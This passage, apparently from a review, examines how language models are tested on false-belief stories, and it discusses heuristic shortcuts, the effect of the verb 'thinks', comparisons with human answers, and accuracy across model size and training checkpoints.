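The Sean passage mentions the box first and the basket last, so a model that always favours the place mentioned last will name the basket, whatever Sean saw. This is a weakness in the test, because such a model will get the true-belief version right without using any information about Sean.

Trott and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios and produced 16 versions of each, for 192 passages in all. The versions vary four features, each with two settings: whether the character knows the object was moved, whether the cue is explicit or implicit, which location the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. Each scenario has one version for every combination of settings.

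Small changes in word order are enough to vary the order of the locations. In a scenario that Kouwenhoven and colleagues use as an illustration, a man called Ed comes home with his keys and a bag, and Seana later moves the keys from the hall (Start) to the study (End):

| First mention | Last mention | What Ed does | What Seana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall | study | drops his keys in the hall, then his bag in the study | takes the keys from the hall to the study |
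| hall | hall | drops his keys in the hall, then his bag in the study | takes the keys to the study from the hall |
| study | study | drops his bag in the study, then his keys in the hall | takes the keys from the hall to the study |
| study | hall | drops his bag in the study, then his keys in the hall | takes the keys to the study from the hall |

Each of these four orders occurs with both cues, and each of the eight combinations has two versions, one in which Ed saw the move and one in which Ed did not. The 192 passages therefore form 96 pairs with the same scenario, cue and order of locations. The right answer is the Start location in one passage of each pair and the End location in the other.

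A rule that ignores the difference between the two members of a pair will give the same answer for both, so it will get exactly one right. Its accuracy over the whole set will be 50%, however elaborate the rule is.

### How simple rules score

The table shows what several rules would score on the 192 passages. The last column uses a stricter method that Kouwenhoven and colleagues apply in part of their analysis. It counts an answer as correct only if the model is right with both the explicit and the implicit cue in otherwise identical passages.

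| Rule | False-belief passages | True-belief passages | All passages | Right with both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose End | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the first-mentioned place | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the latest-mentioned place | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose Start after "thinks", End after an action verb | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess at random (on average) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
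| Choose End if the character watched the move, otherwise Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule based on "thinks" is especially important because the models in these studies do lean towards the Start location after that word. The rule is right on every false-belief passage with an explicit cue, so a researcher who tested only those passages, which resemble the classic Sally-Anne question, would see a perfect score. Under Kouwenhoven and colleagues' stricter method, the rule never passes, because it always gets one of the two cues wrong.

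The last rule in the table gets every case right. It uses only whether the character watched the move and which locations are the old and new ones, not the idea that Sean has a belief about where the book is. A model could apply it by responding to particular words. In the Sean story, "watches" occurs only in the true-belief version and "while he is away" only in the false-belief version. In Ed's story, the false-belief version includes the statement that Ed "doesn't see" Seana move the keys.

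The rule works because every story contains exactly one move between two places, so whether the character saw the move determines what the character believes. A character who saw it believes the object is at the End location, and one who did not believes it is still at the Start location.

An intermediate score is equally ambiguous. A model that followed this rule on half of the pairs and chose the last-mentioned place on the rest would be right on 75% of the passages, close to GPT-3's result. Its score would look like partly developed belief tracking, even though neither rule involves beliefs.

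### What the dispute about children adds

The rule resembles the one that Fabricius attributes to young children, except that under Fabricius's rule, a character who watches the move, leaves and returns counts as ignorant again (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025, *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*). Sean goes to the kitchen in both versions of the stories, so Fabricius's rule gives "box" every time and is 50% accurate. Having Sean leave in the true-belief version therefore rules out Fabricius's rule, but not the simpler rule about who watched the move.

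Schidelko and Rakoczy gave some of their 165 children, aged four to seven, a more demanding kind of story with two characters, one with a true belief about the object's location and one with a false belief. A child who always names the real location gets only the true-belief question right, and a child who follows Fabricius's rule gets only the false-belief question right. Fabricius replied that the success in this condition came from the oldest children, and that the youngest were right only 55% of the time. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that his figure includes children who had failed an initial false-belief test. Among those who had passed it, every age group got at least 75% of the true-belief questions right. These children are the relevant group because Fabricius's rule is meant to explain how children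 pass false-belief tests.

If a story had two characters, a language model could not rely on the word "watches" merely appearing somewhere in the text, because it might describe one character while the final sentence concerns the other. The model could still succeed by checking whether each character watched the object being moved, so even this design would not isolate belief tracking.

Rivière and colleagues used a simpler check of whether a model connects the knowledge to the right person. They kept the 192 passages and changed only the name in the final sentence, so that it concerned the character who had moved the object. That character always knows where the object is, so the End location is always the right answer, and what the other character saw should make no difference. But for OLMo 2 13B, a freely downloadable model with 13 billion parameters, the log-odds for the knowledgeable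 character moved towards the Start location when the other character had missed the move. Part of the shift in the original test may therefore reflect a loose association between a character's ignorance and the Start location, regardless of whom the sentence is about.

### What a shift in probability supports

A reliable shift in the right direction is enough to justify the limited conclusion that some difference between the false-belief and true-belief versions affects the model's probabilities in the way a character's belief would. The order of the locations, the choice of cue and a general preference for one word cannot explain the shift, because they are the same in both versions. If the model is a base model, the shift also shows that training on text prediction alone can produce this effect. That is enough to address the question about language and development that interested Trott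 and colleagues, even if the model's accuracy is poor.

To claim that a model answers such questions correctly, a researcher needs separate accuracy figures for true-belief and false-belief passages, with both cues. An average over the two kinds of passage can hide the fact that a model is right about nearly all the characters with false beliefs and wrong about nearly all those with true beliefs. To make a claim about what the model would write, the researcher also needs its generated answers.

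Showing that a model tracks *Sean's* knowledge requires something like the test with the other character's name, while showing that it tracks his *belief* requires stories in which belief and observation lead to different answers. For example, Anna might phone Sean in the kitchen to tell him that she has put his book in the basket. He should look in the basket even though he did not watch the move. In another story, Sean might watch her move the book to the basket but be away when she moves it again, to a drawer. He should still look in the basket, although the book neither started there nor is there now. A rule based only on whether Sean watched the move gives the wrong answer to the first story and no clear answer to the second.

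A model might handle those two stories with another rule, such as "the last place the character saw or heard about". At some point, a rule that handles seeing, hearing, being told and being deceived becomes hard to distinguish from keeping track of beliefs. For this reason, Trott and colleagues want to test language models with the approach Halina proposed for apes, which uses many experiments that signal the same mental state in different ways. Their own stories vary the wording around a single kind of event, so the 192 passages are much less varied than a reader might expect from their number.

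The absence of a shift is also hard to interpret. With only 12 scenarios, the test can miss a weak or uneven effect. And a reasoning model that shows no shift might still give the right answer, for the right reason, after writing a few lines of reasoning.

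## Experiments comparing next-word probabilities with human answers

Trott and colleagues published their GPT-3 experiment in Cognitive Science in 2023, and later comparisons of this kind have mostly followed its design. They tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with about 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They gave the model each of the 192 passages separately, so it could not learn from one to the next.

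The human participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, and earned a dollar each. To keep them, too, from learning across passages, Trott and colleagues gave each person only one. After reading it, participants moved to a new page and typed a single word to finish the last sentence. They then said where the object had been at the start of the story and where it was at the end. These two questions serve the same purpose as the memory and reality questions that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith put to children.

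GPT-3's log-odds shifted towards the object's new location, as they should, when the character had watched the move. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 18.6, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The model gave the right location a higher probability than the wrong one on 74.5% of passages, and the right location was its most probable next word on 73.4%. Of the 613 adults whose answers Trott and colleagues kept, 82.7% were right. GPT-3 also gave relatively more probability to the object's original location when the story mentioned that location first, although the order of mention should have made no difference.

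### From 1,156 participants to 613

Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people. They excluded 13 who were not native English speakers, 513 who got at least one of the two location questions wrong, and 17 who completed the sentence with a word other than the two locations. They set these rules in advance, but excluding nearly half the sample is unusual, and it changes the result. Before the other exclusions, participants who named one of the two locations were 73.1% accurate, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. If other words count as wrong answers, human accuracy is 55.8% and GPT-3's is 73.4%.

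The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the excluded participants answered. About 880 participants named one of the two locations, and about 645 of them were right. The 613 who stayed in the sample gave about 507 of those right answers, which leaves about 270 excluded people with about 140 right answers, or half. Random typing would give this result. Always naming the object's real location, the mistake three-year-olds make, would also give it, but these people had just failed a question about where the object was. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the location questions named neither place. The more likely explanation is inattention or automated programs posing as participants, and Trott and colleagues point to known problems of both kinds on Mechanical Turk.

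The figure of 82.7% is therefore a fair estimate for adults who read the story carefully, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, but a poor one for online survey takers in general. GPT-3's score of 74.5% was not filtered in the same way. It covers all the passages, not just the 86% on which GPT-3 answered both location questions correctly. However, GPT-3 had the whole text available when it completed the sentence, while people had to remember a page they had left. Careful readers are the right comparison for what humans can do, and they did better than GPT-3, though they still scored well below the near-perfect level that psychologists often assume for adults.

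### Testing whether the model accounts for human answers

Both GPT-3 and the participants responded to what the character knew. Perhaps, then, people finish these sentences using the same patterns in language that GPT-3 had picked up. To test this, Trott and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each person's answer:

log-odds that a person answers Start = a + b × (GPT-3's log-odds) + c × (whether the character missed the move) + terms for the cue and the order of the locations

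GPT-3 might give the same log-odds, say +0.5, to two passages, one in which Sean missed the move and one in which he watched it. If the log-odds reflected everything about a character's knowledge that affects readers' answers, people would answer "box" equally often for both passages, and c would be zero. GPT-3's log-odds would then "explain away" the human effect. If people still answer "box" more often when Sean missed the move, they are responding to something the log-odds do not reflect.

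Adding Sean's knowledge to a regression that already included GPT-3's log-odds still improved the fit to people's answers, by 30.4 on the same likelihood-ratio scale. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to the statistics of language cannot fully explain how people do the task, at least to the extent that GPT-3 captures those statistics.

That qualification is needed because a model's log-odds are an imperfect measure of what a text implies and also reflect quirks of the particular model. This noise leaves some of the effect of language statistics in the knowledge term. An estimate above zero for that term is therefore weaker evidence that language statistics are not enough, although an estimate of zero would have been strong evidence that they were. The gap in accuracy, which does not depend on the regression, also suggests that language statistics are not enough.

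Trott and colleagues also tested other GPT-3 models, the smallest of which had an estimated 350 million parameters and did no better than chance. The largest base model, davinci, was right on 60.4% of passages, 13 percentage points below text-davinci-002. This gap weakened the claim that text prediction had produced text-davinci-002's result, since much of that model's accuracy seemed to depend on its additional training. Nobody outside OpenAI could investigate this, because the company did not publish the models' training data or sizes, and it later withdrew text-davinci-002.

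### Forty-one open-weight models

Trott and colleagues published a second study at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They tested 41 base and instruction-tuned models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. They reused the passages and the 613 human answers from the first study. The second study therefore replicates the findings about models but adds no evidence about how well people do, and any peculiarity of the original sample carries over.

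After correcting for the number of tests, Trott and colleagues found that 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to the character's knowledge, all in the right direction. Their likelihood-ratio statistics ranged from 11.9 to 21.4, and GPT-3's 18.6 falls within that range. When the researchers analysed all the models together, the log-odds of the Start location were 1.5 lower in the true-belief versions, where the character had watched the move. In natural logarithms, this means the odds were about 4.5 times lower.

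Accuracy averaged only 56.4%, while a model that ignored the character's knowledge would get 50%. OLMo 2 13B had the best score, 74.5%, which matched GPT-3's. Its base version did as well as its instruction-tuned versions, so a model can reach GPT-3's level without separate training to follow instructions, which davinci's results had left in doubt.

No model accounted for the human effect. In the baseline regression, adding the character's knowledge improved the fit by at least 123.6 for every model. These values are not comparable with the 30.4 for GPT-3, because the earlier regression allowed the effect of knowledge to differ between scenarios. Trott and colleagues also compared how much more often people and models chose the Start location in false-belief passages than in true-belief ones. With equal numbers of each kind of passage, this difference is twice the accuracy, minus 100%, so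 it is about 65 percentage points for the human readers and 49 for the best model.

Changing the final sentence to include the word "thinks" affected people about as much as it affected the average model, so the same method does not guarantee that people will do better than models.

### The effect of size

The researchers tested whether the accuracy of 41 models could be predicted from their number of parameters, the amount of text they were trained on and whether they were instruction-tuned. Only the number of parameters had a reliable effect, with accuracy rising by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Together, the three properties accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy between models.

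The larger models in the study give no support for extending this line to predict that a model ten times the size of OLMo 2 13B would match people. OLMo 2 32B, with more than twice as many parameters, did worse than the 13B version. In the supplementary test of seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, Llama 3 70B Instruct did best, answering correctly on 73.4% of passages. None of the seven accounted for the human effect either.

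The ranking of individual models is also less certain than the trend. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on the same passages, using the correction for longer words described earlier. Their results at the end of the main phase of training average 52% for the 1B model, 57% for 7B, 64% for 13B and 73% for 32B, so accuracy rises steadily with size and the 13B model is not exceptional. The two teams measured at different points in training and scored the words differently, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

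Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the larger of their 17 models were more accurate on false-belief passages but less accurate on true-belief passages. The human participants also found true-belief passages a little harder, but the difference was much smaller. The team suggests that this imbalance may be why even large models fail to account for the human answers. If so, increasing size alone will not close the gap, because lower accuracy on true-belief passages partly offsets the gains on false-belief ones.

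The evidence on training text is also limited. Models in the same family usually train on similar amounts of text, so five families offer few distinct amounts to compare. Models in the same family also tend to give similar answers, so the 41 models provide far fewer than 41 independent pieces of evidence. Rivière and colleagues allowed the effects of size and training text to depend on each other, and found that a model needs both to do well. The Pythia models, which trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, performed at chance regardless of size.

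### Predicting which passages people find hard

A model that is less accurate than people can still resemble them if it tends to make errors on the same passages. Trott and colleagues measured this resemblance in two ways. The simpler was to correlate each model's log-odds with the log-odds calculated from human answers. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 13B had the best result, with its log-odds accounting for 26% of the variation in the human ones (R² = 0.26). Larger models again did better, with R² rising by about 0.09 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

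An R² of 0.26 is hard to judge by itself. The 613 answers come to only about three per passage, so some of the variation in human answers is chance, which no model could predict. But any model that gives the Start location a higher probability in false-belief passages will correlate with human answers, because people also choose Start more often in those passages, and this accounts for some of the 26%.

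The other measure deals with this by testing how much a model's log-odds improve a regression that already includes the character's knowledge, the cue and the order of the locations. It uses the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as the regression fits better and rises by 2 for every extra term, so lower is better. Adding a model's log-odds changed the score by between +2, which means the fit did not improve, and about −8.

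Without the penalty, a change of −8 corresponds to a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 10. Adding the character's knowledge to a regression that already included the log-odds gave a statistic of at least 123.6. The character's knowledge therefore helps a great deal in predicting the human answers, and even the most helpful model adds little more. People and models are similar mostly in their broad response to the character's knowledge, and there is only slight evidence that they find the same passages difficult.

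### Whether exposure to language is enough

The results bear on the question about children that prompted both studies. Language alone can teach some of this behaviour, since models trained on text become sensitive to what a character knows. But people may be using something besides the statistics of language, because no model accounts for the human effect.

The first point holds only if the models were not trained on the test passages. The passages were new when GPT-3 completed them, but they had been public for some time before the 2026 study. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and did not find the passages. They found that the later training text of OLMo 2 includes FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. So although the base model was still trained to predict text, some of that text was of a kind no child hears. Llama,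 Gemma and Qwen cannot be checked in the same way because their developers have not released the necessary training data.

The amount of text GPT-3 was trained on is a more serious problem. Comparing GPT-3 with a ten-year-old understates the gap, because children pass the test years earlier. Trott and colleagues cite a rate of 3 to 11 million words a year, at which a four-year-old would have heard 12 to 44 million words. GPT-3's total is at least 4,500 times as large. If a model needs that much text to become sensitive to beliefs, its success is not evidence that children could learn this from the language they hear. Rivière and colleagues likewise found that the OLMo 2 models scored above chance only after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

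Trott and colleagues suggest that the amount of text a learner needs may depend on the learner's size, and they note that an adult's neocortex has about 850 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters. They admit that comparing synapses with parameters is problematic. Children also hear language while watching what people do, which may let them learn more from each word.

If models fall short of people after reading thousands of times more text, it is harder to believe that people owe their performance to word statistics alone. Trott and colleagues call the shortfall particularly striking for this reason. A defender of the language hypothesis can still reply that people extract more from the same words, but then has to explain what allows them to do so. The explanation may turn out to be the innate or social contribution that the hypothesis was meant to replace.

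*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) tested two small models trained on about as much language as a child hears. One was trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million, including speech to children. Both got 7 of 11 Sally-Anne questions right. On another set of 11 unexpected-transfer questions, the smaller model got 4 right and the larger 7. Guessing between two possible answers would give at least 7 out of 11 more than a quarter of the time, and ten of the questions in each set are variations on a single original. The results therefore don't show whether the models have any sensitivity to characters' beliefs.

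Researchers could also compare models trained mainly on dialogue with models trained mainly on essays, as Trott and colleagues propose. This could help distinguish between the ways in which psychologists have proposed that language helps children reason about beliefs. Comparing existing models cannot do this, because they have all been trained on text of every kind.

### The same behaviour by different means

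Even if a model trained on only as many words as a child encounters matched human performance, that would not show that people learn to reason about beliefs from language. Trott and colleagues point out that the same behaviour may arise in several ways. People who can reason about beliefs write stories in which characters act on false beliefs. A model that learns to predict those stories will reproduce the pattern, whether the writers' ability was innate, learned from language or learned in some other way.

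A close statistical match would not remove the problem. Trott and colleagues describe a study in which the internal states of language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in people's brain activity. Some took this as a sign that the brain also works by predicting words. But Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth then found that models trained for other purposes, such as translation, predict brain activity about as well.

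*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides some evidence about how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct does the false-belief task. It identifies components that register when a representation, such as a belief or an out-of-date photograph, differs from the current state of the world. The older autistic children in the studies Bloom and German reviewed passed the false-photograph task but failed the false-belief task, so people can have one ability without the other. If the model depends mainly on mechanisms that handle both, it probably reaches its answers in a partly different way from most people. The paper does not rule out that the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

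### The models outside the sample

The conclusion that language statistics are not enough to explain human performance also has a weakness, because it generalises from the particular models tested. A better learner, given only text, might match humans. Trott and colleagues' later wording fits the evidence better than their earlier wording. In 2023 they stated that other mechanisms "are also responsible" for the human ability. By 2026 they wrote only that it "might well depend" on them, and in a talk that February Trott (2026) called the statistics of language "(currently) insufficient" to account for human performance.

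Neither study includes the strongest later models, and the 2026 sample excludes closed models altogether. Its best score of 74.5% therefore does not show what leading models can now do, and Dhole describes most such childhood tasks, when put into words, as trivial for them. But a high score from a leading model would not show what can be learned from text alone, because that requires a model trained on nothing else, and the most capable models no longer meet that condition. Their developers rarely disclose the training data, and the training often includes human ratings or rewards for correct answers. Trott and colleagues avoided models trained on human ratings in 2023 because the behaviour of such models no longer reflects the statistics of language alone.

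## How the word "thinks" changes the answer

The wording of the final sentence affected people and models about equally, although no model in these comparisons responded to a character's knowledge as strongly as people did. People and models were both more likely to name the Start location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Many models did this even in the true-belief stories, where Sean watched Anna take the book out of the box, the Start location.

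### From GPT-3 to people

Trott and colleagues first noticed the effect in GPT-3, which leaned towards the Start location after "thinks" and towards the End location after "goes to get". In their regression, the odds of Start over End were about 19 times as high with "thinks" as with "goes to get" (a log-odds difference of 2.93). What Sean had seen affected GPT-3's answers with both wordings, but more strongly with "goes to get". In 2023 the team only remarked that a model might be able to learn a link between "thinks" and false beliefs from text.

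Trott and colleagues re-examined the effect in 2026 using their 41 models. Each person had given a single answer, so to make the models' results comparable, they also converted each model's log-odds to answers, Start if positive and End if negative. They then fitted a logistic regression to each model's answers. Its coefficient for the cue is the change in the log-odds of answering Start when an action replaces "thinks", so a negative coefficient means that the model is more likely to answer Start with "thinks" than with an action.

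The models' coefficients ranged from −11.67 to +1.5, with a mean of −1.6 and a median of −1.08. The coefficient for people was −1.02, at the 49th percentile of the models, so their odds of naming the Start location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks". The median is a better guide than the mean because the mean is affected by extreme values. A coefficient of −11.67 would make the odds more than 100,000 times as high, and 192 passages are too few to establish an effect that large. Logistic regression produces such values when one feature predicts the answers almost perfectly.

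Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language are in principle enough to explain the average size of the cue effect in people, but not the effect of a character's knowledge. The close match is less impressive than it looks because the percentile depends on how many small models are in the sample. The effect grows with model size. The coefficient falls by about 2 for each tenfold increase in parameters, and all seven of the larger models in the supplementary test showed the effect. The human answers also came from the first study, which the team had not designed to test this idea.

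### Why "thinks" hints at a mistake

"Sean knows the book is in the basket" presupposes that the book is there. Linguists call "think" a non-factive verb because "Sean thinks the book is in the basket" leaves open whether it is. The hint that Sean is wrong comes from the speaker's choice of "thinks" over "knows".

Rouillard and Schwarz explain the principle behind this in *Presuppositional implicatures*. When two sentences differ only in how much they take for granted, a speaker should choose the one that takes more for granted, as long as that is appropriate. "Mary believes that 2+2=4" sounds odd because the speaker could have said "knows", and "John opened all his eyes" sounds odd because the speaker could have said "both".

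A speaker may have a harmless reason for avoiding "knows", such as doubting that the listener will accept the fact. In 2008, the linguist Emmanuel Chemla explained why listeners often draw a stronger conclusion. Suppose a woman says "John believes that I have a sister". If she believed she had a sister and expected the listener to take her word for it, she should have said "knows". She can expect the listener to take her word, because people do so when a speaker talks about her own family. The listener therefore infers that she does not believe she has a sister.

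"John believes that Mary has a sister" is a much weaker hint, because the speaker may not know about Mary's family. Rouillard and Schwarz use such pairs to argue that the strength of the inference depends on whether the speaker is a reliable source on the matter.

Trott and colleagues suggest that this kind of hint, called an anti-presupposition, causes the cue effect. In the false-belief stories, the narrator is completely reliable about where the book is and has already told the reader that Anna put it in the basket. If Sean believed this too, the narrator could have written "knows". "Sean thinks the book is in the basket" is therefore odd in the same way as the sentence about Mary and arithmetic, while "Sean thinks the book is in the box" sounds natural. Someone who has to fill in the last word may choose "box" because it sounds more natural, even when "basket" fits the plot.

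A model could learn this preference from ordinary writing. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suits a speaker who is unsure whether Bo went, or who knows that Bo did not. If "thinks" mostly appears in such contexts, a model will associate it with a gap between belief and fact. Trott and colleagues suspect that this is easier to learn from text than tracking what Sean saw, because the association is tied to a particular word. The model still has to represent where the book really is in order to favour the other place.

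Neither team measured how often "thinks" introduces a false statement in the models' training text, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned the pattern from Sally-Anne stories themselves, in which a character who "thinks" something about an object's location is usually wrong. They propose testing this by training a model on text with those stories removed.

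At least one model applies the association even where the plot rules out a false belief. When Rivière and colleagues changed the final sentence to concern the character who had moved the object, OLMo 2 13B still favoured the Start location after "thinks", as if Anna might be mistaken about where she had just put the book. "Thinks" raised the log-odds of the Start location by 3.19 in base 2, which makes the odds about nine times as high. That is more than twice the shift produced by whether the *other* character had seen the move. A human reader might dismiss the hint as a slip by the narrator, but Rivière and colleagues did not test these sentences on people.

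### A similar error in children

Children who can pass the false-belief task often make the same mistake on true-belief stories, possibly for a related reason. Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy (2022), in *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems in the true belief task?*, report that children get these stories right again only from about the age of ten. The question itself may mislead them, because people rarely discuss someone's view of a situation unless it could be mistaken, as Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks...*. In an experiment that Schidelko and Rakoczy describe, children had no difficulty once the experimenter warned them that they were about to hear "a baby question".

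The parallel between children and models is only partial. Children also answer incorrectly when the experimenter asks where Sally will *look*, so their difficulty does not depend on the verb "think". Models favour the End location when the final sentence describes an action.

### The crossover between false and true beliefs

A tendency to choose the Start location improves accuracy on false-belief passages, where Start is right, and reduces it on true-belief passages, where Start is wrong. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this pattern in their 17 models. Replacing "thinks" with an action lowered the odds of a right answer on false-belief passages and raised them on true-belief passages. The two effects differed by 2.07 in log-odds (95% interval 1.70 to 2.46). Trott and colleagues found the same effect, but measured it by the location chosen instead of by accuracy.

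The pattern is easiest to see in the four OLMo 2 base models. The table gives their accuracy at the end of the main phase of training, with 48 passages behind each figure:

| Character's belief | Final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False | "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True | "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
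| True | "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

For the 13B model, "thinks" raises accuracy on false-belief passages from 54% to 94% and lowers it on true-belief passages from 90% to 19%. (One sentence in the paper says "thinks" hurts false-belief performance, but these figures and the rest of the paper show the opposite.) The wording hardly affects the 1B model, which does poorly on false-belief passages either way.

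The difference between false-belief and true-belief passages measures how much each model responds to what the character saw, and it was smaller with "thinks" than with the action. With "thinks", the 13B model chose the Start location on 94% of false-belief passages and 81% of the matching true-belief passages, a difference of 13 percentage points. With the action, the difference was 44 points. For the 32B model, the differences were 33 points with "thinks" and 58 with the action. Part of the reduction is a ceiling effect, since a model that names the Start location almost every time has little room to name it more often.

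The 7B model's perfect score on true-belief passages is misleading, because with the action sentence it chose the End location on 94 of 96 passages, whatever the character had seen. This suggests that the action sentence may push models towards the End location, just as "thinks" pushes them towards the Start. "Sean goes to get the book from the basket" sounds as if the book is there. Comparing only two sentences can't show how much each contributes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two verbs, and they recommend adding others such as "believe" and "assume". An action that can easily fail, as in "Sean looks for the book in the", would be another useful comparison.

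Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe the cue effect as equally strong in models of all sizes, but their result does not rule out the growth with size that Trott and colleagues found. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' 95% interval for the change per billion parameters runs from −0.03 to 0.00. At −0.03, a 70-billion-parameter model would differ from a very small one by about 2 in log-odds, which is a large effect.

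### Instruction tuning and reasoning training

The crossover is already strong in base models, so it does not depend on later training to follow instructions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues expected this instruction tuning to help, because rewarding a model for serving its user resembles the pressure on people to cooperate in conversation. Instruction tuning did weaken the crossover, reducing the action sentence's disadvantage on false-belief passages by 0.37 in log-odds, but the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.72, so the true reduction could be close to zero.

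Rivière and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo 2 13B. Later training clearly improved its accuracy on false-belief passages with an action, but its accuracy with "thinks" stayed much the same, and it still tended to name the Start location after that word. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that later training markedly reduced OLMo 2 32B's accuracy on true-belief passages.

The crossover was stronger in reasoning models. The disadvantage of the action sentence on false-belief passages grew by 1.09 in log-odds (95% interval 0.24 to 1.93), and performance on true-belief passages was also worse. Kouwenhoven and colleagues infer that reasoning training specialises models for false-belief passages with an explicit cue, at the expense of more general ability.

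That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only two of the model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, included reasoning versions, which helps explain the wide interval. More importantly, the researchers scored the next word immediately after the story, without letting any model reason first. The result shows that reasoning training changes a model's immediate predictions, but not how these models would answer after reasoning about who saw what.

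### Belief reasoning and test design

Kouwenhoven and colleagues caution that the crossover does not rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs. A learned association with "thinks" could interact with such reasoning, sometimes helping a model answer correctly and sometimes hindering it. The researchers could strengthen or weaken the effect by altering a model's internal activations, which shows that the association influences the answer, but other factors may influence it too. Human results support this caution, since adults lean the same way after "thinks" and can still reason about beliefs. The larger OLMo 2 models also chose the Start location more often when the character's belief was false, with both final sentences. Either belief tracking or the simpler rule about who watched the move would produce that pattern when combined with a bias.

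Without true-belief controls, a false-belief test can give a model credit for a word association. A researcher who used only false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would report 94% for OLMo 2 13B and 56% for the 7B model, and the larger model would seem to have nearly mastered the task. Adding true-belief stories with the same ending reverses the order, with 56% for the 13B model and 62% for the 7B.

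## When the behaviour appears during training

Developers sometimes save copies of a model's parameters during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can give each copy the false-belief test. The order in which the model learns to answer different questions can be evidence of how it answers them. Suppose Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it while he is away. To work out that Sean will look in the box, a reader has to know both of these facts. Psychologists call a representation of such events and locations a situation model. A model that tracks Sean's belief should be able to answer factual questions about the story at least as early as it answers questions about the belief. A model that gets the belief right while still getting the facts wrong is probably using a shortcut.

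Rivière and colleagues looked for this order in two families of models with public checkpoints, Pythia and OLMo 2. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens each, and the OLMo 2 models on 4 trillion or more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2's training. Pretraining, the main phase, takes at least 90% of the computation and uses mostly web pages. Mid-training is shorter and uses selected web pages, academic papers, mathematics and some instructions with answers. The developers run mid-training several times with the data in different orders and average the resulting models. Post-training follows in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sample answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for answers that a program can check.

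### Size and amount of text

Rivière and colleagues used the 192 passages to test checkpoints of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and of the 1B, 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models. The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size, and OLMo 2 1B stayed near chance although it was trained on 13 times as much text as Pythia 12B. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, and only towards the end of pretraining. The researchers conclude that a model needs both size and a large amount of training text.

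Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in design and in the kind of text they were trained on, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of training text. Checkpoints of a single model are better evidence, because its size and design stay the same. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B needed at least 300 billion tokens before its accuracy settled above chance. Pythia's training stops at about that amount, so larger Pythia models might have improved with more text.

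An accuracy near 50% can also hide a change in how a model answers. Averaged over its checkpoints, Pythia 12B was right on 34% of false-belief passages and 64% of true-belief passages. It therefore favoured the End location about two thirds of the time, whether or not the character had seen the move. Pythia 1B had almost no such preference. The larger model was moving towards the answer three-year-olds give, which is the object's real location.

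### Grammar long before false belief

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the false-belief test with BLiMP, a grammar test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They report that OLMo 2 scored above 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training data, but needed 12.5% of the data to score above chance on the false-belief test.

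The first figure is probably a misprint for 0.5%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe the second point as about 25 times later, which fits 0.5% but not 0.05%. Their appendix also shows the 7B model reaching the grammar result within 25 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of its pretraining text. Grammar comes far earlier whichever figure is correct.

The model's grammar scores then stayed high, while its false-belief scores rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next. The 7B model's accuracy on false-belief passages worsened during training, so its above-chance average depends on the true-belief passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues infer that a model may need grammar to follow the stories, but that grammar and more training text don't guarantee success.

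Other models may well learn in a similar order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that models of different designs and sizes went through the same phases. But they studied word prediction in general. Three factors explained up to 98% of the variation they measured: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Some model families could therefore fit this pattern without having a phase in which they learn to track beliefs.

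### Two sets of figures for OLMo 2 13B

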